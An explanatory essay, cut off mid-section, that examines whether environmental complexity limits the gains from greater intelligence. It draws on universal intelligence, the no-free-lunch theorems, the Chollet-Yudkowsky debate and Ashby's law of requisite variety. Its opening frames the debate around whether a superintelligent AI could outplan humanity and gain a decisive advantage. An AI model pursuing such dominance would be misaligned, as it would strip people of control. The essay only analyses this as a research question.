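# Does environmental complexity put a ceiling on useful intelligence?

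## The argument and its terms

The ceiling argument concerns how much an agent can gain by becoming more intelligent. It starts from the premise that nobody can do better at a task than the task allows. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a careful child, and a perfect guesser still gets about half of fair coin tosses wrong. If enough real-world tasks are like these, a machine far more intelligent than any human might do only slightly better than a human.

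People mostly use the ceiling argument in debates about artificial intelligence, as a reply to an older argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could design better machines, which could design better ones again, until they left human intelligence far behind. This argument is usually accompanied by the worry that a machine so far ahead could outplan everyone else and get its way. Someone can accept all of Good's reasoning and still doubt that greater intelligence would bring that much power, and the ceiling argument is one way to explain that doubt.

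It needs a few terms. An agent's *environment* is everything outside it that turns its actions into observations and results. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and *planning* means choosing actions by working out their later consequences. The *ceiling* of an environment is the best result that any policy can achieve there with given sensors, actions and data. *Headroom*, a word used in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), is the distance from the best humans' results up to that ceiling. With these, the argument has four premises:

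1. Every task has a best achievable result.
2. In a simple enough environment (or, in another version, an unpredictable enough one) humans are already near it.
3. A better planner therefore gains little there.
4. A small gain is not decisive, in roughly the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense of a lead that lets one party get its way against all others combined.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, most plainly states the claim that humans are already near the ceiling. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They think many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no amount of skill removes because the events themselves are partly random, and that human performance is essentially at that limit. Their two test cases are forecasting geopolitical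 events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

The main source for the claim that greater intelligence brings small gains, and that these are not decisive, is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They argue that superior information processing is worth less as plans reach further into the future. They imagine a contest between an AI that plans over years and humans who use AI tools for bounded jobs, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and they doubt that the long-range planner would have much of an edge. AI Impacts replies that this argument makes the gap smaller than one might have expected but doesn't show that it is near zero.

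If $V^*$ is the ceiling and $V_h$ is the best human result, any agent's gain over humans is at most $V^* - V_h$, so if this headroom is small, the gain is small. Nearly all the dispute is about whether humans are close to the ceiling, which would take measurement to settle, and whether a small gain can decide a contest, which depends on the contest.

### Intelligence as performance across environments

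Asking what more intelligence would achieve requires a notion of intelligence that is separate from success at any one task. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives a short proof of why. For any agent in a single environment that involves no chance, one can build a second agent that replays a list of the first agent's actions and ignores everything it sees. Both get the same score, so the score can't show which agent is thinking and which is replaying a list. A tie at the maximum score on one task is therefore weak evidence about how the same agents would do on another.

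Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the definition from which much of this literature still starts. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Agent and environment take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. An environment $\mu$ is a computable rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each possible history. In any one environment the rewards add up to at most 1. Writing $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, the measure is

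$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all such environments and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

The sum is at most 1 because no $V_\mu^\pi$ exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. (Legg and Hutter use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, and for any such code the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all programs is at most 1.) The sum amounts to the agent's expected reward when its environment is drawn at random with those weights. An agent therefore maximizes the sum if it keeps updating its beliefs about which environment it is in and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter named this agent AIXI. No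 computer can run it, because no program computes $K$ in general.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that AIXI is best on average, which is weaker than being best in every environment. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Yes wins the note and No loses it. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player is answering Yes, but in the thirteenth round Yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who never spotted the pattern may answer No and survive.

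So the premise that a best result exists is easy to establish. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of performance across environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Any other set of weights with a finite total would still bound the sum, however. The formula doesn't show where humans stand. Legg and Hutter say that this is hard to know without experiments, and suspect that a brain so specialised for human senses might not score very high. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, because machines can gain speed and memory and make exact copies of themselves in ways that brains cannot.

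### A race for one prize

The word "ceiling" often covers three claims: that a best result exists, that gains shrink on the way to it, and that the stronger party cannot decisively beat the weaker one. The first two claims do not imply the third.

Suppose several teams are racing for a single patent, and a team of ability $x$ needs $100 + 100/x$ days. No team can finish in under 100 days, and the gains from ability shrink quickly as teams approach that limit. Raising $x$ from 1 to 10 saves 90 days, from 10 to 100 saves 9, and from 100 to 1,000 saves less than one. Yet a team with $x = 100$ always beats a team with $x = 10$, by 101 days to 110. The slower team gets no share of the patent, even though its time is only ten per cent above the limit.

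The less able team could still win by luck. Suppose each team's finishing time varies independently around its average, following a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5 days, the abler team wins about 90% of races. With 50 days, it wins about 55%, though over 101 such races it still takes the majority about 85% of the time. These odds depend on the gap between the teams relative to the noise, not on either team's distance from the ceiling. If the teams were instead dividing a market in proportion to their speed, a small lead in speed would bring only a small lead in market share. The premise that small gains are not decisive therefore depends on how prizes are shared out, and facts about headroom alone cannot establish it.

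A published model has much the same shape. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence is a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1: with probability $\beta$ the agent picks the best hypothesis on offer, and otherwise it picks at random. Each test takes the same time whoever runs it. If a fraction $r$ of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next pick is productive is

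$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

An agent with $\beta = 0.9$ finds productive hypotheses nearly nine times as fast as one with $\beta = 0.1$ when such hypotheses are very rare, about 1.7 times as fast when half of all hypotheses are productive, and no faster when all are. In the easiest simulated setting, the speed-up fell to about two however large the gap in intelligence. Going from $\beta = 0.9$ to perfect selection added at most 12% in any setting.

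This shows clearly how an easy world makes differences in ability matter less. But part of the cap comes from the set-up, because $\beta$ stops at 1 and an agent can only choose among the hypotheses it is given. It cannot think of a better hypothesis, or of an experiment that rules out fifty at once. A factor of two is also an enormous lead in a race for one patent.

Whether gains diminish at all can depend on how we measure them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a system whose average time between mistakes climbs towards infinity while its share of correct answers only approaches 100%. Similarly, chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying strength, so the same progress can look steady in ratings and exponential in strength. "Diminishing returns" therefore means little without a stated measure for both the ability that goes in and the results that come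 out.

### What intelligence costs and what it is good for

The phrase is also ambiguous because it can mean either that each further step in intelligence is harder to produce or that each further step is less useful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses both senses. Its case against an all-powerful superintelligence includes diminishing returns to extra reasoning in open-ended, real-world domains and to further training on human writings that AI systems have already absorbed. Only the point about reasoning concerns the use of intelligence. Barak and Edelman make the two points separately. Their claim about long horizons concerns how useful further intelligence is, while their claim about scaling laws (regularities that tie an AI system's performance to its data and computing power) concerns how hard it is to produce.

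According to the ceiling argument, superhuman planning would be of little help even if it needed no computing power. Evidence about how much computing power it needs bears on when or whether such planners might arrive, not on how useful they would be. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. But they also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. For as long as that lasts, developers can meet steeply rising computing requirements. *Universal Intelligence* leaves computing resources out of its definition of intelligence, on the ground that if a rat could learn and solve problems at a human level, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

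Ord similarly divides the limits that might stop AI from improving. Most of them (the energy of one star, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network) restrict how much intelligence anyone can build. Ord also lists the limits of intelligence itself, which are the relevant ones here. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn things, could lose a game to an opponent who starts with an advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.

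### Four ways to be complex

The premise that humans are near the ceiling refers to a "simple enough" environment, and simplicity has at least four meanings that come apart.

One measure of complexity is description length, the $K(\mu)$ of the formula above. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense because a very short program prints it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Another measure is the number of states the environment can be in, which can be large even when the description is short. A twelve-digit counter, for example, has a trillion states but can be described in one line.

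The complexity of an environment is different from the difficulty of computing the best action in it. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure in which the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Its description is very long, but doing nothing is an optimal policy. They suggest calling a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex.

Finally, an environment can be unpredictable. In another of their examples a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to say "one" every time, and it wins half the rounds. The rules take a sentence, and no intelligence, however great, can win more often on average. (With biased coins there is something to learn, and a player who keeps count does better than one who doesn't.)

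AI Impacts uses three familiar games to show how these differences affect headroom. Tic-tac-toe is simple in every sense. It has 5,478 legal positions, looking five moves ahead is enough, and almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. The ceiling against a competent opponent is a draw, and humans have reached it.

Chess has short rules and no randomness, but it has more than 10^44 positions by current estimates, and nobody has found a shortcut to the best move. The best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997, so even champions who had devoted their lives to the game were playing well below the best possible level. Similarly, if a physicist one day wrote the laws of nature on a single page, that would show that the world has a short description, but not how close humans are to the ceiling it puts on useful intelligence.

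After a few bounces, a pinball's path depends on differences too small for anyone to measure, so no person or machine can plan a shot that far ahead. This leaves a machine little room to predict the ball better than people do. It may still score higher, because it could react faster or hit the ball in ways that keep it out of the most chaotic parts of the table.

Returns to intelligence can thus be small in both very simple and very complex environments, in tic-tac-toe because everyone already knows the best move and in pinball because nobody can work it out. Anyone who argues that the real world has a low ceiling has to say which game it resembles. They would need evidence that humans already find the best action if it resembles tic-tac-toe, or that better reasoning doesn't reduce errors if it resembles pinball.

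### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the classic example of behaviour shaped more by the environment than by the agent. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), he described an ant crossing a beach. Its path looks complicated because it detours around pebbles and ridges of sand, but the ant is following simple rules. Simon thought much the same was true of people.

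In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Horswill find a related idea in Simon's earlier work on organisations. In Simon's account, people of limited ability decide well enough because fixed procedures and a division of labour leave each of them a manageable problem. Everyday surroundings also make problems manageable. Shoppers don't have to remember where a particular grocery store keeps its butter, because every store has a dairy section they can recognise from a distance.

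This gives the ceiling argument some support. People have long arranged their surroundings so that ordinary intelligence is enough for ordinary purposes, and a genius is probably no faster than anyone else at everyday tasks like finding the butter. But doing a task well enough is different from doing it as well as possible, and we can't tell from the ant's path how much faster the ant could have crossed. Agre and Horswill also point out that agents with different senses and available actions face different tasks, even in the same surroundings with the same goals. An estimate of headroom that assumes human eyes and hands may not apply to a planner that has neither and can monitor a million sensors at once.

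## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

The no-free-lunch theorems are the best-known mathematical limits on general-purpose learning. Roughly, they show that every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems. If the real world were like that average, extra intelligence would be worth nothing, and the theorems would strongly support the ceiling argument.

### The two theorems

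One no-free-lunch theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), concerns a learner that sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to guess the rest. Only the unseen inputs count towards its score, since otherwise it could do well just by memorising. Loosely, given any two learning algorithms, each outperforms the other on the same number of possible labellings.

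Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple special case. Take a finite set $X$ of inputs and a finite set $Y$ of labels, and let $L_A(f)$ be the fraction of unseen inputs that algorithm $A$ gets wrong when $f$ is the true labelling. Averaged over every possible $f$, this is

$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f:X\to Y} L_A(f) = 1-\frac{1}{|Y|}$$

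With two labels the average error is one half, whatever the algorithm.

A small case is easy to check by hand. Suppose a learner has seen the bits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next two, seeing the fourth bit before it guesses the fifth. There are four possible continuations, and the table shows how many correct guesses each of three rules makes.

| Continuation | Guess the commoner bit so far | Guess the rarer bit so far | Repeat the last bit |
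|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No cleverer rule would help. Whatever the learner has seen so far, the next bit is 1 in half of the remaining continuations and 0 in the other half, so any guess is right half the time. (The scoring matters a little. Wolpert (1995) noted that some algorithms do beat others on average when the penalty is the square of the error. A guess in the middle of the range, for instance, is never very far off.)

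The other theorem concerns search. In Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, an algorithm looks for good values of an unknown function $f$ by trying inputs one at a time, and it can use what it has found so far to choose the next. Let $d_m$ be the list of values it finds in $m$ tries. Then for any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

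where the sums run over all possible functions between two finite sets. An algorithm that climbs towards high values therefore finds them no more often, on average, than one that heads downhill or one that picks at random. Only new points count here too, so an algorithm gets no credit or blame for revisiting old ones. Computing time is also outside the theorem.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each on data kept out of its training and picking the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which means picking the one that does worst. Under the theorems, the two do equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Wolpert uses this average to show that an algorithm does well only to the extent that it suits the problems it is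 used on. He doesn't conclude that all problems are equally likely or that researchers should choose the worst method.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against an intelligence explosion. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, as an octopus's is in being an octopus.

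Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem in a similar way in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with realistic amounts of all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

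But they don't conclude that humans are near the ceiling. They think that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is bad at chess by any objective standard, and they want AI that outperforms humans at everything important. Their energy argument also depends on tasks having little in common, because a system that learns something useful for many tasks doesn't have to spend energy learning it again for each one.

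Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.) The reply accepts the theorem but not its relevance, because the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Its main example is Laplace's rule of succession, for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule is

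$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

This follows from treating every possible bias as equally likely beforehand. Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. Someone who instead treats every *sequence* of flips as equally likely never learns from past flips. After a thousand heads, they still give tails a 50% chance, because they assumed that a thousand heads followed by a tail was as likely as a thousand and one heads.

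How much does the rule gain, and what does it risk? One way to score a forecaster is to charge $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for each flip, where $p$ is the probability they gave to what happened. Always saying 50% costs exactly one bit per flip. Laplace's rule, over $n$ flips with $h$ heads, costs a total of

$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{h}$$

For 100 heads in a row, the rule's total loss is 6.7 bits, compared with 100 for the forecaster who always says 50%. The rule's worst case is 50 heads and 50 tails, where its loss is 103.0 bits. So over 100 flips, its loss can be 93 bits lower than that forecaster's and is never more than about 3 bits higher. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's average loss over 1,000 flips is about 846 bits, compared with 841 for a forecaster who knows the bias from the start.

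The no-free-lunch theorems still apply here. Laplace's rule uses fewer bits than always predicting 50% on only about 3.5% of all 100-flip sequences, those with at least 61 heads or at least 61 tails. Averaged over all sequences, it uses about 2.3 bits more. But this matters only if lopsided sequences are as rare in the real world as they are in a list of every possible sequence.

Laplace's rule also misses obvious patterns. If heads and tails alternate perfectly for 100 flips, its log loss is 103.0 bits, the maximum for that many flips. A better forecaster could assign half its initial probability to Laplace's rule and a quarter to each of the two alternating sequences. The table gives the log loss in bits over 100 flips.

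| Forecaster | All heads | Alternating | Fair coin, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Laplace's rule | 6.7 | 103.0 | 102.3 |
| Laplace's rule plus alternation | 7.7 | 2.0 | 103.3 |

A forecaster that learns to recognise one more pattern does about one bit worse where the pattern is absent and about a hundred bits better where it is present. MIRI's reply roughly equates more general intelligence with learning more patterns in this way, and ranks forecasters by how many kinds of patterned world they do well in. The lowest is a rule that always predicts 73%, followed by Laplace's rule, a human, and finally a method called Solomonoff induction.

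### A prior that favours short descriptions

Solomonoff induction extends the last forecaster's approach from alternation to every computer program that might be producing the data. It starts with some belief in each program and favours short ones, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. This starting assignment of belief is called a *prior*. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) see Solomonoff induction as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts with Occam's razor. As with AIXI, no computer can run it exactly.

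Under Solomonoff's prior, which makes simpler problems more likely, some algorithms do better than others on average. Lattimore and Hutter consider a problem with $2^n$ inputs and two labels, where the learner knows all but a fixed number of the labels. They show that for large enough $n$, some algorithm gets fewer than half of the remaining labels wrong on average. The proof relies on the labelling that gives every input a 1. A short program produces this labelling however many inputs there are, so it keeps a fixed share of the prior probability. An algorithm can gain by guessing 1 whenever all the known labels are 1, and do no worse than chance the rest of the time.

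Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result extremely weak, since it shows that the advantage is above zero but not that it's large. They also show that a preference for simplicity can go badly wrong when the examples are poorly chosen. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight strings finds that every label is 0. The simplest guess is that the rest are 0 too, which is wrong for all eight. If the examples were chosen by coin toss, the learner would very likely label every string correctly.

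An uneven prior is not always enough to escape the theorems. For search, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which all algorithms tie on a finite set of problems. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the values of any function in the set must always give another function in the set. Igel and Toussaint think practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, nearby points on a map of real hills have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would remove the hills. For learning, *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that allows some inputs to be much more common than others. A limit remains, but it depends on how widely the data are spread, not on the number of conceivable inputs.

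Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems tend to have short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased towards solutions that do too. They used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried, whereas random data can hardly ever be compressed. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image, and gave these to networks designed for computer vision. The networks predicted well even though the images had no meaningful spatial structure.

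In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. This is good evidence that one kind of learner can do well on many kinds of problem. It's weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people choose which data to collect and how to organise them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 paper, raises this possibility and also questions whether smoothness, small weights and short descriptions are all the same thing as simplicity. If much of the order comes from the people who prepare the data, a learner's advantage may be smaller on messier tasks.

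### Why this prior and not another?

Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter assumed a prior and then found that some algorithms suit it, as the theorem implies. This seems right, because knowing that the world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, and averaging over all possible priors makes the algorithms perform equally well again.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, have a nice example of the difficulty. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? Most people would say 0, because $f(x)=x$ fits. But so does

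$$f(x) = x^3-4x^2-6x+9 \pmod{19}$$

which returns 9. In fact $19^{16}$ functions fit the three observations, and they're divided equally among the 19 possible answers.

Expecting simple guesses to keep working because they have worked in the past is itself a prediction from past cases to new ones, so the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of these functions, in which only those that give the right answer survive each day. If every function is equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth, so evolution also needs a favourable starting point.

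Some authors defend simplicity as a means to an end. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) gives one such argument, in which a learner must choose from a limited class of hypotheses to have a guarantee of reliable results. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Sterkenburg as saying that such an argument doesn't need the truth to be simple. The paper still expresses scepticism, calling the word "simplicity" vague and noting that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature and society. Choosing the limited class is also a problem. Ebtekar and colleagues put $f(x)=x$ and its odd-looking rival into families of 361 functions each, so family size gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

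Their own answer is to prefer *accessible* rules, meaning those that a short program can produce using all the information the learner already has. They prove that another method can predict better than this one only to the extent that the other method's code already contains information about the data. This guarantees that the learner won't do much worse than it would with any other rule it could have used, but guaranteeing that it does well still requires an assumption about the world.

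A second kind of no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't depend on averages or priors, shows that no learner succeeds on every learnable task. For any prediction rule, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, the bit the rule doesn't predict. If the rule is a computer program, another program can generate this sequence and therefore predict it perfectly.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows that failures are also far more common than successes, where success means making only finitely many mistakes on an infinite sequence of bits. After a learner's last mistake, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so there is at most one success for each finite beginning up to that point. The successes are therefore countable, like the whole numbers, while the failures are uncountable. So Chollet was right that no learner is good at everything. But Belot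 also quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's observation that for any learning machine, it is possible to build another that learns everything the first can and more. No machine is therefore the best learner, and this result gives no reason to think that improvement stops at any particular level.

### An exception in self-play

The search theorem has an exception when there's an opponent. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (Wolpert and Macready, 2005) studies a player who practises by trying combinations of moves and replies, then commits to one move. An opponent who knows the payoffs then picks the reply that is worst for the player.

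In the smallest example, the player has two moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and every payoff is either 1/2 or 1. That makes 16 possible games. Suppose the player has tried one reply to each move, and got 1/2 with move A and 1 with move B. Move A's worst case is then 1/2. Move B's other reply is equally likely to give 1/2 or 1, so its worst case averages 3/4. B is therefore better than A by 1/4, averaged over the games that fit these results. The advantage is still 1/4 if the opponent knows only a quarter of the payoffs.

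The original theorem covers only scores that depend on the values the player has already found. This score depends on a reply the player may never have tried, so the theorem doesn't apply. Wolpert and Macready find no such free lunch in ordinary biological coevolution, where nobody picks a champion to face an opponent later. The exception is narrow, but it shows that some ways of preparing for a rival are better than others, even with no assumptions about the game.

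### Simple worlds and the ceiling

The no-free-lunch theorems show that greater intelligence brings no benefit when averaged over every possible world. This applies to human intelligence as much as to superhuman intelligence. In a typical one of those worlds, people would predict things no better than octopuses do, and science would never have worked. The theorems therefore can't place a ceiling near human ability in particular. At most, they support the version of the argument that relies on unpredictability, and only for the parts of the world that are close to random.

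The no-free-lunch theorems give no support to the version of the ceiling claim that relies on simplicity. If a world has a short description, a good learner can gain a great deal by finding it. Returns may still run out, as they do once everyone has noticed that a coin always lands heads. But a short description may not be obvious. A short program can produce the digits of pi, yet they look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. A forecaster who knows only Laplace's rule would gain almost nothing from studying a million of these digits, while one who worked out where they came from could predict all the rest.

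## Requisite variety and the information a controller can use

Someone who forecasts a flood perfectly may still have no way to stop it. What an agent achieves depends on what it can observe and do, as well as on how well it predicts. Work that began in the 1950s in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, puts exact limits on both observation and action.

### Ashby's law

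In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist Ashby (1956) described control as a kind of game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. The regulator's task is to keep the outcome the same whatever the disturbance. To keep the game from being too easy, Ashby assumed that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

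For example, a wheel has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a regulator is supposed to keep it at 0. A disturbance moves the wheel forward by zero to seven places. The regulator detects how far it has moved and can either leave it alone or turn it back one place.

| Knocked forward by | Position if left alone | Position if turned back one | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
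| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The wheel ends in one of four positions, and no other way of choosing responses could reduce that number. Each response brings only one disturbance to any given position, so two responses bring at most two disturbances there. Eight disturbances therefore need at least four positions. By the same reasoning, $r$ disturbances met by $c$ responses leave at least $r/c$ outcomes. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities.

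Now let the regulator turn the wheel back by more places.

| Responses available | Fewest final positions | Disturbances it can cancel exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 2 | 5, 6 or 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

A regulator with fewer than eight responses cannot hold the wheel at 0 against every disturbance, however intelligent it is. With eight, it has perfect control if it knows which one to use. A ninth adds nothing, because turning the wheel back eight places is the same as leaving it alone. The law therefore sets both the minimum number of responses for full control and the point beyond which more responses don't help. Whether returns diminish before that point again depends on the measure. As responses are added, the number of positions where the wheel can end up falls steeply and then hardly at all, but each response up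 to the eighth cancels exactly one more disturbance.

The eight responses also have to be suitable. Eight buttons that all turn the wheel back one place are no more useful than one.

The law is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table and, as Ashby stressed, does not depend on experiment. No new device can break the law, but a new device can change the table. Someone who fits a brake to the wheel, for example, no longer needs eight responses.

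### The same law in bits

Some disturbances are more likely than others, and counting possibilities ignores this. Entropy takes it into account. For a quantity $X$ whose values $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits per flip, because its result is easier to predict.

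Let $D$ be the disturbance, $R$ the response and $E$ the outcome. The law then becomes

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - K - H(R) + H(R\mid D)$$

Here $K$ is buffering, the uncertainty that the surroundings can absorb without any change of response. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, which relies on $K$ because its shell makes most blows harmless, with an unarmoured fencer, who relies on $R$ and has to parry each thrust.

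The last term, $H(R\mid D)$, is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, it stands for ignorance of which action to choose. If the wheel's regulator has all eight responses but picks among them at random, $H(R)$ and $H(R\mid D)$ are both 3 bits, so they cancel and the outcome is as uncertain as if the regulator had done nothing.

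The proof starts with the joint entropy of $D$ and $R$, which can be expanded in either order, so $H(D)+H(R\mid D)=H(R)+H(D\mid R)$. By the definition of buffering, $H(D\mid R)$ is at most $H(E\mid R)+K$. And $H(E\mid R)$ is at most $H(E)$, because knowing $R$ never increases uncertainty about $E$ on average. Combining these gives the law.

As Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out, $H(R)-H(R\mid D)$ is the *mutual information* between response and disturbance, written $I(R;D)$. It is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells about the other. So the law also reads

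$$H(D)-H(E) \le K + I(R;D)$$

The uncertainty a regulator can remove is at most the amount the surroundings absorb plus the information its response carries about the disturbance. If the wheel's regulator has all eight responses but its sensor reports only whether the wheel moved at least four places, the sensor supplies one bit. At least two bits of uncertainty then remain, the same minimum as for the regulator with two responses and a perfect sensor.

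Because of buffering, a controller can manage with less variety than its environment, although people often quote the law as saying it needs as much. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food, which can only make its random movements faster or slower. It still copes with a complicated environment because wandering is usually enough to take it somewhere better.

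### What a cleverer regulator could add

Intelligence can help a regulator make better use of its observations. Ashby describes a heated water bath and someone approaching with a cold flask to put in it. The thermostat reacts only when the water starts to cool, so it can never hold the temperature perfectly constant, because then it would receive no signal to act on. A person watching the door could turn up the heat in advance. But reasoning can't produce information that the observations lack. If nothing observable distinguishes a cold flask from a warm one, even the best possible reasoner has to guess.

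In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect must guard against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. It needs at most 10 bits a second to tell which are present. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres that each carry 20 bits a second, or 2,000 in total, so a wider nerve would not help it guard against these dangers.

In the other exercise, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him reports for eight hours a day, at 60 letters a minute and two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of what full control would require. Even with perfect reports, the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders in a twelve-hour day.

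A military genius with the same signallers could not counter every manoeuvre either, but winning the battle doesn't require that. Most manoeuvres probably make no difference to the result, and a better general would have the signallers report on the ones that do. Ashby's law doesn't limit how much a general could gain by choosing better which 576,000 bits to receive. It also doesn't tie the ceiling to human ability, since an army can hire more signallers and a machine can read more than one report at a time.

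### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a result of much the same form for the control of any physical system. They distinguish *open-loop* control, which acts without measuring the system (such as a sprinkler on a timer), from *closed-loop* control, which measures it first (such as a thermostat).

Let $X$ be the state of the system before the controller acts, $X'$ its state afterwards, and $C$ the action the controller chooses. The measure of success is the fall in entropy, $\Delta H = H(X)-H(X')$. The theorem is

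$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

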